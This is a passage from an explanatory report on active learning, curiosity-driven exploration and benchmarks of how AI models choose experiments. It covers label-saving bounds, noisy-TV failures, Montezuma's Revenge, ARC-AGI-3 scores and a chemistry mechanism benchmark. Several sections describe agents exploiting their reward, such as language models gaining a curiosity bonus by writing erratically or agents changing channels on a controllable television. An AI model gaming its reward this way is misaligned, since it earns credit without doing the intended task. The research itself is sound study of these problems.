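labels. The corresponding passive count is on the order of d ν/ε², so the saving on such problems is at most about 1/ν.

With 10 per cent noise and a target of 1 per cent excess error, active learning needs 100d labels and passive learning needs 1,000d, a tenfold saving. At a target of 0.1 per cent, the counts rise to 10,000d and 100,000d, so the saving is still tenfold. Without noise, the advantage of binary search grew as the target got stricter.

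The proof uses a distribution that shows why choosing which examples to label doesn't save more labels. With these numbers, 76 per cent of the draws are of a single easy example whose label is always the same. The rest are spread evenly over d − 1 hard examples. Each hard example's label is like the toss of a biased coin that lands one way 58 per cent of the time, and the learner has to find out which way. This takes on the order of 144 tosses per coin (one over the square of the 8-point bias). One coin gives no information about another, so the active learner can save labels only by no longer requesting them for the easy example.

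In this construction, skipping the easy example saves a factor of about four (1/0.24) rather than ten. The formulas leave out constants like this, along with logarithmic factors and the dependence on the required confidence. The proof also sets the constant in the lower bound at only 1/125, so for these numbers the bound guarantees little more than one label per hard example. "Tenfold" is therefore a rough guide to how the saving scales, not a prediction for any particular dataset.

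Noise at the same overall rate can also do much less damage. Suppose the instrument that tests the metal part gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whatever the load. The best rule has a 10 per cent error rate here too, but no single label is close to random, so the learner can repeat each of the ten tests in its binary search seven times and take the majority answer. That takes 70 tests, and all ten majority answers are correct about 97 per cent of the time. If repeating a request only returns the same label, the learner can request labels for close neighbours instead, as Hanneke and Yang's algorithm does. Choosing which examples to label loses most of its advantage when the noise is concentrated in examples whose labels are nearly random, or when the class doesn't contain the true rule.

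Until recently, it was unclear whether every class could get even the 1/ν saving. The algorithm in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) requests about 2θνn labels on average after seeing n examples, plus terms that grow more slowly. With 10 per cent noise and a coefficient θ of 2, it requests labels for about 40 per cent of the examples. At the same noise level, with a coefficient of 5 or more, the bound is no better than labelling everything. In mid-2025, *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* still described it as established that active learning can't, in general, do significantly better than passive learning without assumptions about the noise.

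Hanneke (2025) settled the question in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* by showing that, for every class, the leading term of the optimal label count is the passive count multiplied by a factor proportional to ν. The disagreement coefficient no longer appears in that term. In the example with 10 per cent noise, active learning can therefore cut the number of labels roughly tenfold, up to constants and lower-order terms, even for classes such as intervals.

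The older, pessimistic view was still right about how the label counts grow. For a fixed noise rate, the active and passive counts both grow as 1/ε², so choosing which examples to label saves only a constant factor, although a factor of ten is still significant. Hidden bands also remain hard to find under the new theorem, because Hanneke and Yang's lower bound includes a search term as well as the noise term. The search term is the smaller of the star number and 1/ε. At 10 per cent noise and 1 per cent excess error, it is about 100 for intervals, no more than the noise term. If both rates are 0.1 per cent, the noise term falls to about d, but the search term rises to 1,000 while the passive count is about 2,000d, so most of the saving disappears even though the labels are almost clean.

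### Active against random selection in practice

The early experiments found moderate savings. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, a linear classifier learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s using less than a third of the labels, and did about as well as one trained on all 2,000. On five standard datasets, decision trees trained by active learning used 40 to 82 per cent of the labels, a reduction by a factor of 1.2 to 2.5. Compared with trees trained on all the labels, their error rates ranged from about three percentage points lower to about one point higher. The design ruled out reductions of more than about fivefold, because it labelled the first tenth of the data in full and at least a tenth of the rest.

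The theory gives little guidance for modern neural networks. A large network can change its label for almost any single example without changing its other answers, so its star number is very large and the worst-case guarantees are too weak to be useful. Any savings depend on the data and on which of the many possible fits training tends to find, so researchers have to measure them.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection of answer pairs to label in online direct preference optimisation (DPO), using the same number of labels for each. In online DPO, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. The active method first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, and then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in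 the model's implied score. The experiments covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters, on datasets for harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

Active selection gave no consistent improvement. With Qwen3-1.7B and a strong reward model as judge, both methods produced answers that beat the starting model's about 50 to 60 per cent of the time, with no statistically significant difference between them. With GPT-5-mini as judge, active selection did worse. Each cycle of selecting, labelling and training also took about 20.2 times as long with active selection.

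The clearest benefit of active selection was stability. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness, random selection sometimes severely degraded the model. Its average score on seven general benchmarks fell by 9.55 percentage points with one judge and 12.35 with another, with standard deviations of around 15 points between runs. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point with either judge. The benefit was far smaller for stronger models, and the added stability never led to a meaningfully higher win rate.

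Oh and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already taught the models most of what they needed, and that a model's own fresh answers are informative enough for random pairs to work well. The selection rule may also be part of the reason. If a model already scores one answer far above the other, the judge's verdict is usually easy to predict, so the expected information gain is low. The experiment tested only this one rule, and its labels came from automated judges, which are much cheaper than human ones. The result is good evidence against spending twenty times as long to use this method, but weaker evidence about choosing data in general.

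Some results with smaller models are more favourable. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) compares ordinary training with active learning for BERT, an older and smaller type of language model, in languages such as Icelandic and Slovak. Training versions of the models that estimate their own uncertainty improved performance and reduced the amount of data needed. This fits Oh and colleagues' explanation, since models for these languages have had less pretraining, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for the comparison to test it.

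### What to assume in a forecast

The theory suggests that the number of labels an AI system saves by choosing its own data should vary by field, because large savings need low noise, a good hypothesis class and queries that take few resources. A forecaster may therefore need a separate estimate for each field.

The most obvious difference between sources of labels is how noisy they are. Proof checkers and software tests give nearly noiseless labels, so the noise bound hardly limits the saving. If the labels are human preferences and even the best available model would mispredict a quarter of them, the saving on the hardest problems is only about fourfold.

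The hypothesis class matters partly because ν includes error from the model's failure to fit. A system with a poor model of chemistry has a high ν even if its assays are perfect. If a better model reduced ν from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the limit on the saving would rise from about tenfold to about a hundredfold. Better models could therefore make it more valuable to choose which labels to collect, and this is one way that progress in AI could speed up further progress. Improving the model stops helping once most of the remaining error comes from the labels themselves.

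The cost of queries includes everything needed to choose and answer them, such as collecting unlabelled examples and computing which to pick. If labels make up a third of a project's cost, spending a tenth as much on them cuts the total by only 30 per cent, before counting the cost of selection. Inventing queries can save far more than picking from a pool, but only if someone or something can answer them. A laboratory can usually set any temperature requested, but a doctor may be unable to diagnose an X-ray that a computer generated.

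Some of the most valuable discoveries may be more like finding the hidden band than finding the cut-off. If one compound in 100,000 kills a bacterium, and tests of similar compounds give no hint of which one it is, even an ideal selection method has to test about 50,000 on average. More robots would speed up that search, but choosing compounds better would help only if the system could first learn enough chemistry to rule some out.

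## Curiosity as a way of gathering data

An active learner picks questions for something else to answer. An agent in a game or a laboratory, however, often has to reach a situation before it can learn about it, which can take a long run of correct actions. In reinforcement learning, *exploration* means acting to find out what happens instead of repeating actions that already earn reward. Researchers often encourage it with an *intrinsic reward*, which an agent gets for novelty, surprise or learning rather than for success at its task. They usually call this curiosity.

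### A lock with twenty steps

Suppose a game contains a lock with 20 steps. At each step the player presses one of two buttons. The correct button leads to the next step and the wrong one sends the player back to the start. The game gives no reward until the lock opens.

A player who presses at random gets all 20 right with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million tries. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent also starts by pressing at random. It shifts its policy towards actions that led to reward, so it can't improve until it has succeeded once by chance.

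A player who remembers the longest sequence that has worked, repeats it, and then tries each button in turn needs at most two tries per step, or 40 in all. (The number falls to 21 if the player infers that when one button fails, the other must be right.)

This works because the reset shows the player exactly where the mistake was. If the game accepted all 20 presses and only then revealed whether the lock had opened, even a player who never repeated a sequence would need about 500,000 tries on average. Curiosity can help only when the agent can see some sign of progress before the reward.

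### Rewards for novelty and for learning

The simplest intrinsic reward uses visit counts. The agent's total reward is the task's reward plus a bonus i, which depends on n(s), the number of times the agent has been in situation s:

i = 1/√n(s)

If the agent has been at the start of the lock 10,000 times, going there again gives a bonus of 0.01, while reaching a new step gives a bonus of 1. The agent therefore learns to return to the furthest step it has reached. As it visits that step more often, the bonus there shrinks, and going further gives a larger one.

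Counting doesn't work when the agent almost never sees exactly the same thing twice, as with camera images. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the counts with *pseudo-counts*, which come from a model of how likely each situation is. A familiar room seen from a slightly new angle is then treated as partly visited.

Another option is to reward the agent for failing to predict the consequences of its own actions. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used

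i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next situation, φ is a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers called features, φ̂ is the agent's prediction of those features, and η sets the scale. The bonus falls as the agent learns what its actions do.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent a more artificial prediction problem. They set up a network f with random weights that never change, and trained a second network f̂ to copy its output in the situations the agent visits. The bonus is

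i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The output of f has no meaning in itself, but a neural network makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so a large error suggests that the situation is new.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who proposed a prediction-error reward in 1990, switched a year later to rewarding improvement in the predictions. In the version that Schmidhuber (2008) sets out in *Driven by Compression Progress*, the agent compresses the record h of everything it has observed, and its reward is the number of bits it saves by learning:

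i = L_old(h) − L_new(h)

Here L is the length of the compressed record, measured before and after the agent updates its model. A related version from 1995 rewards information gain, which is the distance between the agent's prior and posterior. The average of this distance is Lindley's expected information gain.

### The noisy television

Suppose one of the rooms has a screen that shows heads or tails at random every second. The best prediction gives each a probability of one half, so the squared error is always 0.25. Everywhere else, prediction error falls as the agent learns, so an agent that maximises prediction error ends up staying in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

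Information gain doesn't have this flaw. If the agent begins with no idea how often the coin lands heads, the first toss gives it 0.28 bits of information. After a hundred tosses, the next one gives it about 0.007 bits, because the agent already knows the odds well. Learning progress fades for the same reason. Schmidhuber points out that by this measure white noise is as boring as a dark room, since the agent can't improve its predictions of either.

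A curiosity bonus based on visit counts also fades if the noisy screen has only two pictures. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that agents using counts reliably avoided noisy screens in small grid worlds. With white noise on a large screen, though, every picture is new, so the count never rises above one and the bonus doesn't fade.

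Pathak and colleagues dealt with noise through their choice of features. They trained φ on a side task, inferring each of the agent's actions from the images before and after it. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with that task, so the features tend to omit them and the agent earns no reward for watching them. The method fails when the agent causes the noise itself. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and let the agent control it. The picture now depended on the agent's actions, so the features had to include it, but the agent still couldn't predict it. The agent could collect reward by changing channels without getting further through the maze.

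Random network distillation removes the randomness from the prediction problem, because f always gives the same output for the same picture. But *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) warns that if the noise keeps producing new pictures that are varied enough, the agent may never learn f well and may stay stuck watching the noise.

Learning progress looks like the best answer in theory, but it is hard to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to do it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested a learning-progress reward on images of handwritten digits, where some images always led to the same next image and others led to a random one. The reward fell to zero for both kinds after about 150 steps. A rival method designed to resist noise took about 400 steps, and until then it gave the two kinds different rewards. This is encouraging, but a set of digit images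 is much simpler than a laboratory.

### Montezuma's Revenge

For years the standard test of exploration was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and collects keys to open doors. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps. Burda and colleagues compared random network distillation with two alternatives on this and other Atari games. All three used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

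| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Pitfall! |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 1,859 | −3 |
| Prediction error | 400 | 1,712 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 6,464 |

This was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It needed 1.97 billion frames, which is more than a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

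The agent with the prediction-error bonus did worse than the one with no bonus because of the "noisy television" problem, in which an agent is drawn to events it can't predict. The experimenters had set the game to repeat the player's last action at random, so at a doorway the agent could never predict which room it would be in next, and it went back and forth between two rooms.

Even the best agent rarely finished the first level, though it often found 22 of the 24 rooms. The level has six doors but only four keys, and the last room is behind two of the doors. The player has to leave two easier doors shut to save keys for those, but opening the easier doors brings immediate reward. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus was enough for short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not for plans like this one.

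A demonstration can avoid the whole problem. In the 2018 work on Montezuma's Revenge, each game started from a chosen point in a single recorded playthrough. On the lock, the player would start one press from the end, then two, and so on, so that success is always close.

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the game score from training. Agents that maximised only their own prediction error still outscored random play in 70 to 75 per cent of 48 Atari games, depending on the features used, though they did worse than random play in some. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is partly because game designers put new sights where they want players to go. Chemistry laboratories are not arranged this way, so the result may not carry over to them.

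### Curiosity in language models

A language model training on mathematics problems faces a problem similar to the lock. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model gets no reward for intermediate words and one score for the finished answer.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added curiosity to this kind of training. They first tried sorting answers into cells by a numerical summary and counting the visits to each cell, but most answers fell into the same or neighbouring cells. They then designed two bonuses that don't need counts.

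The first is for the *actor*, the model that writes the answer. It measures how improbable the model found its own words:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

Here q is the question, oₜ is the t-th of T tokens (words or pieces of words), and π is the probability the model gave that token. The bonus is 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5. Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a fraction of the reward for correctness, so that it can't make up for a wrong answer. Unfamiliar correct answers therefore gain the most, and confident wrong answers lose the most.

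The second bonus comes from the *critic*, a network that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. The critic has several output heads, each trained on a different sample of answers, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions. These predictions differ most for kinds of answer that are rare in training, so the bonus works much like one based on visit counts.

The gains were small. Training with GRPO, a method that scores each answer against others to the same question, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 9.2 to 48.2. Adding the actor bonus raised it to 50.6, but when the bonus stayed at full strength throughout training, the average was 48.2, the same as without it. With PPO the average was 46.5, and a critic with 16 heads raised it to 48.6.

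The noisy television problem may explain why the actor bonus has to fade. Yang and colleagues note that when a model writes text, the only randomness comes from its own choice of words, because each token is just added to the text so far. A model with the actor bonus can therefore get a larger bonus by writing more erratically, like an agent that controls the television's remote. The cap and the fading limit how much it can gain this way.

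*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) goes further and argues that random variation in a model's output isn't investigation. It compares two agents studying a new material. One generates varied hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and keeps the failures in its context. The other maintains competing hypotheses, predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the most informative experiment, and uses the result to choose the next.

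To count as curious in their sense, an agent has to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes during the task, choose actions to improve them further, and retain the improvement after its context is gone. An open-ended agent must also decide what to investigate. They criticise CDE because its actor bonus measures how unusual the model's own text is, which can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about the world.

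This criticism is fair for the actor bonus but weaker for the critic bonus. The critic predicts the checker's verdict, which is the environment's only response in a mathematics problem. Amayuelas and colleagues could still object to the timing, because CDE's critic improves between rounds of training, while an investigator has to revise a prediction before choosing the next experiment.

The best reply to the paper's argument is based on *in-context learning*, in which a model's predictions improve as observations build up in its context, while its weights stay fixed. The paper accepts that this could meet its first two requirements but denies that it meets the others, because task reward drives the model's actions and the improvement is lost when the context is cleared. But a model could have learned during training to choose informative actions, because those often lead to reward later.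 The paper itself says that when nobody can inspect how a system chooses its actions, its curiosity should be considered unproven rather than absent.

It also proposes tests that could settle the question. One gives the agent several actions of similar value for the task and checks whether it prefers the most informative. Another clears the context and checks whether the agent's predictions are still as accurate. The paper cites a 2026 finding that language-model agents come across useful information in their environment and then fail to act on it, so the evidence so far leans towards the paper's view.

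Some systems come closer to what the paper recommends. WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses in plain English about how its environment works, revises them as results come in, and seeks out observations that those hypotheses predict badly. Of the rewards tested, the old prediction-error reward worked best. Rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate.

### Wider learning or cheaper learning

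A higher score can mean that a model has learned to do something new, or that it now succeeds more often at something it could already do. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 64 tries at each question and counted the questions it got right at least once.

Reinforcement learning on 200 practice problems raised the model's number of correct answers from 77 to 81 on a set of 100 questions where it had to use one search result to phrase the next search. Training the model to imitate expert solutions to the same practice problems lowered the number to 73. On 100 mathematics problems, a subject the training left out, the number stayed at 84.

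The rise from 77 to 81 is weak evidence. The model gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. Some of the five gains may not reflect new abilities, since a model that answers a question correctly 2 per cent of the time will fail all 64 tries about 27 per cent of the time. There is stronger evidence for the contrast with imitation, since nine questions were solved only by the reinforcement learning model and one only by the imitator.

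Zhai and colleagues attribute that contrast to self-directed exploration, but their analysis found that the model improved mostly in how it used retrieved information, and less in what it searched for. That improvement is closer to modelling efficiency than to exploration quality. The task also left little to explore, because each question came with only ten paragraphs to search.

In games, curiosity has clearly widened what agents learn. On Venture, an agent with no curiosity bonus scored zero, while one given a bonus by random network distillation beat the average human. Random play would presumably have scored eventually, but when success takes a million random tries, an agent can succeed in practice only if it needs far fewer.

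In language models, curiosity has so far mainly made learning that was already possible more efficient or more reliable. Ordinary training gained 39 points, and CDE's actor bonus added 2.4 more. The best sign that curiosity can do more than this is the share of problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, that the model solved at least once in 16 tries. That share rose from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent, but there are only 30 problems, so the model solved just two more.

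The likely reason is that pretraining on human text has already taught the model most of the steps of the lock. Oh and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the weak results of active selection. If this explanation is right, curiosity should matter most on tasks that human text doesn't cover. Researchers have run few tests of this kind on language models, though benchmarks built from unfamiliar games, such as ARC-AGI-3, come closer to one.

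### When mistakes are permanent

Exploring the lock carries little risk because a wrong press only sends the player back to the start. If a wrong press destroyed the player, even the systematic method would be useless.

Curiosity can also draw an agent towards danger. Once the random network distillation agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus for such moments stays high because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience.

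Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that the danger doesn't depend on any particular bonus. Their theorem covers *asymptotically optimal* agents. In every environment a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current situation. They assume that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever.

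Suppose the agent tries some plan n times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Everything it has seen also fits a different environment, in which one more try would have brought maximal reward for ever. In that environment the agent would keep missing the best reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every plan that a computer could carry out, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

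Some of those plans are fatal. If one has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving n tries is at most 0.999ⁿ, which is below 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 tries. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops getting any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability for it to happen. The guarantee still holds for an agent in a trap, since nothing else could do better from inside it.

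Choosing experiments well doesn't remove the problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq has the guarantee, so the theorem applies.

The theorem has limits as a forecast. It covers unlimited time and gives no date for the disaster, and practical AI systems aren't guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every environment. An agent can also give up that guarantee by deciding that more exploration isn't worth the risk, as AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward given its prior, sometimes does. Under the theorem, no agent can have both the guarantee and safety in a dangerous environment.

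Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. It does this more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero. But Mentee is not guaranteed to find the best policy, because it may never make discoveries that depend on actions the mentor never takes. It is also not completely safe, because it can still misjudge a danger when acting on its own beliefs.

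Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 grid with traps that deducted 30 points on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it on 6.7 per cent of steps and outscored both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The comparison was uneven because the mentor's choices gave Mentee information about the traps that the other agents could get only by risking falling into them.

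Other methods limit exploration to actions the agent can probably undo, or move exploration into a simulator. The first approach would forbid any experiment that uses up a unique sample, and a simulator can't reveal an effect its makers left out. A mentor has a similar weakness in new research, where people may not yet know which actions are dangerous.

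## How well current models choose experiments

Researchers can measure how well a model chooses experiments by giving it a problem whose answer they already know, then counting or limiting the experiments it runs. In 2026, models improved very quickly on some such problems. Evidence on open-ended research is scarcer and much less favourable.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests that compare AI systems with people on unfamiliar tasks. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they checked that a million random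 moves would not win any level after the first.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores each level by comparing a, the number of actions the AI system took, with h, a human baseline:

score = (h/a)²

Moves in the game count as actions, but thinking does not. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A cap limits the extra credit for very quick wins, and later levels carry more weight.

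To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game and took the median number of actions among those who finished the level. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed it. The paper's claim that people can solve all the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

In March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1 per cent. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 0.50 per cent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20 and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10. They scored this low mostly because they failed to finish levels, not because they finished them slowly. Testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level, so a model that finished every level just before the cut-off would still get 4 per cent.

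ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at 160 replays from two slightly later models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The models' most common failure was noticing what an action did but not working out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth action that one key rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also mistook games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted actions testing the wrong rules. Winning a level could also reinforce a mistake. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game with a false theory of what clicking did, then kept that theory in the second level, which required the real rule.

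In these cases the models had often seen what they needed to see. Their failures were more about modelling efficiency than about exploration quality.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the benchmark. Its score depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the 55 private games used for testing such models:

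| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider's harness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The provider's harness uses OpenAI's memory tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. With these tools, Astra did almost as well at the lowest effort setting as at the highest. This suggests that much of its trouble in the standard harness came from losing track of what it had worked out.

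The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because it gives them all the same interface. But the provider's harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who also remember their earlier reasoning. The provider's harness also differs from the harnesses the foundation originally objected to, which contained strategies for particular games. One of those, from Duke University, had raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent while leaving its score on another at 0.

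At maximum effort with the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought even an AI system that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. Early results fitted that view. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition tried as many actions as they could, hoping to win by chance, and the winner scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games.

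ARC Prize now says that brute-force methods still need many actions, but that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as people once it understands a game's rules. Astra wrote the rules in compact symbols and used them to plan several moves ahead. In another harness, where it could run code, it built simulators and planners for individual games, including a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

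This approach suits the games because their rules are deterministic, so a player may need to see an effect only once. Thinking also doesn't count towards the score, so a model can replace trial moves with calculation, though this is expensive. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

Practice on similar games may also have helped. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train models on large numbers of artificial games that resemble the test games, and says something similar probably happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. Keeping the test games private stops a model from memorising their solutions but doesn't prevent this kind of practice.

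### Twenty mechanisms and five experiments

The number of actions in a game can't show whether Astra chose more informative moves or learned more from each one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) separates these two skills by giving every model the same software to analyse its results.

The benchmark consists of 200 simulated chemical reactions in which a catalyst turns a starting material into a product. For each reaction, the model has five experiments to distinguish between 20 possible mechanisms. In each experiment, it chooses the initial amounts of starting material, catalyst and product. The simulator generates noisy measurements at six points in time, and a program fits all 20 mechanisms to the data so far. The model sees only how well each mechanism fits, and then chooses the next experiment.

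Accuracy is the share of reactions for which the true mechanism fits the data best after five experiments. The model's own guess at the mechanism doesn't count, so differences in accuracy come from which experiments it chose. This makes the benchmark an unusually direct test of how well a model explores.

Kuroki and colleagues compared the models with two simple methods. *Latin hypercube sampling* fixes all five experiments in advance and spreads them across the range of possible conditions. *Bayesian optimisation* starts with two spread-out experiments, then uses a statistical model to predict which conditions will leave the least uncertainty.

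| Method | Accuracy after five experiments (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0 |
| Latin hypercube sampling | 46.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.5 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 42.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 |

The tenth model, Mistral Large 3, did about as well as Bayesian optimisation. All ten are older than GPT-6 Astra.

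With 200 reactions, a gap of less than about ten points between two methods could easily be due to chance, so only the two Gemini models clearly beat Latin hypercube sampling. Bayesian optimisation is a weak baseline here because it makes only three adaptive choices and uses no information about the mechanisms.

A third method, which could simulate the mechanisms, beat every language model. After each experiment, it simulated 100 possible next experiments under each fitted mechanism and ran the one with the highest approximate expected information gain. The language models had no simulator and had to choose experiments by reasoning. An agent that can write and run code might build its own simulator, as Astra did for the games, so the models' scores may understate what current agents could do here.

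To find out where weaker models go wrong, Kuroki and colleagues divided the reasoning into four steps:

1. Update beliefs about which mechanisms are plausible.
2. Identify how the leading mechanisms differ.
3. Design an experiment that targets the difference.
4. Predict what each mechanism would produce in that experiment.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded 1,200 written explanations on each step. Every model did well at updating its beliefs, and most could identify how the mechanisms differed, though GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick were worse at this. The weaker models mainly fell behind in designing experiments and predicting their results.

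In one reaction, for example, the catalyst might have needed either to be activated or to bind an extra molecule of starting material. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed an experiment with very little starting material. The reaction would stall if the catalyst needed the extra molecule, and continue if it needed only activation. Mistral Large 3 found the same leading explanations and correctly noted that two of them differed in whether activation was reversible. But it then proposed adding product, which doesn't test that difference directly, and didn't say what pattern in the data would distinguish the two.

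Across the ten models, the grades for experimental design closely tracked accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But two chemists who graded 60 of the explanations agreed less consistently with the AI graders on design than on prediction. The grades may also partly reflect the quality of a model's explanations. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine of the models to follow the four steps, all nine got higher grades for prediction, but none became detectably more accurate.

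It is also unclear why the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so well. Its accuracy barely changed, from 61.0 to 60.5 per cent, when Kuroki and colleagues hid the definitions of the mechanisms and left only labels such as M1 and M2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 44.0 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may therefore come less from reasoning about the mechanisms than from a general sense of which conditions are informative.

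### Training a model to ask better questions

Telling models how to reason didn't help much in the chemistry benchmark, but training has worked better elsewhere. Kriz and colleagues trained a small open model, Gemma-4-E4B, on Twenty Questions, in which the player tries to identify a hidden animal. The reward for each question was its expected information gain over a fixed list of 200 animals. GPT-5 supplied the probability of each answer for each animal. The model could therefore receive a reward for a good question even if the answer happened to be unhelpful.

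The trained model solved more games than the original, both with animals it had not been asked to guess in training and with plants, celebrities and countries. Learning to reason before each question seems to have been important for this transfer, since a version trained to ask questions without reasoning did worse than the original on plants. The original model, which had no such training, solved fewer games when it reasoned first.

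Training also saved time. An alternative method that estimated information gain during play took about 61 times as long per game and was less successful.

Kriz and colleagues also tried a problem similar to the calibration run, where the best first step reveals nothing useful by itself. A model rewarded for information gained over two steps learned to take that first step, and did much better than one trained to look only one step ahead. Looking further ahead helped less in more open-ended questioning.

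The list of possible answers strongly affected what the model learned. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a list containing only mammals, "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward, because the answer was always yes. The trained model did worse than the untrained one when the hidden animal wasn't a mammal. Even on mammals, it did worse than a model trained on a broader list of the same length.

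For a more realistic test, they trained a separate model on a medical version of Twenty Questions and had it question a simulated patient. After five questions, GPT-5 chose a diagnosis based on the conversation. On 95 skin cases with diagnoses that weren't on the training list, accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.7 per cent. On 92 cases from specialties outside the training, it rose from 84.8 to 90.2 per cent. Together, these gains amount to only nine more correct diagnoses out of 187, so the evidence for transfer to medicine is encouraging but weak. Because the model was trained on a medical guessing game, the result also doesn't show that training on guessing animals would transfer to medicine.

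### Planning a whole study

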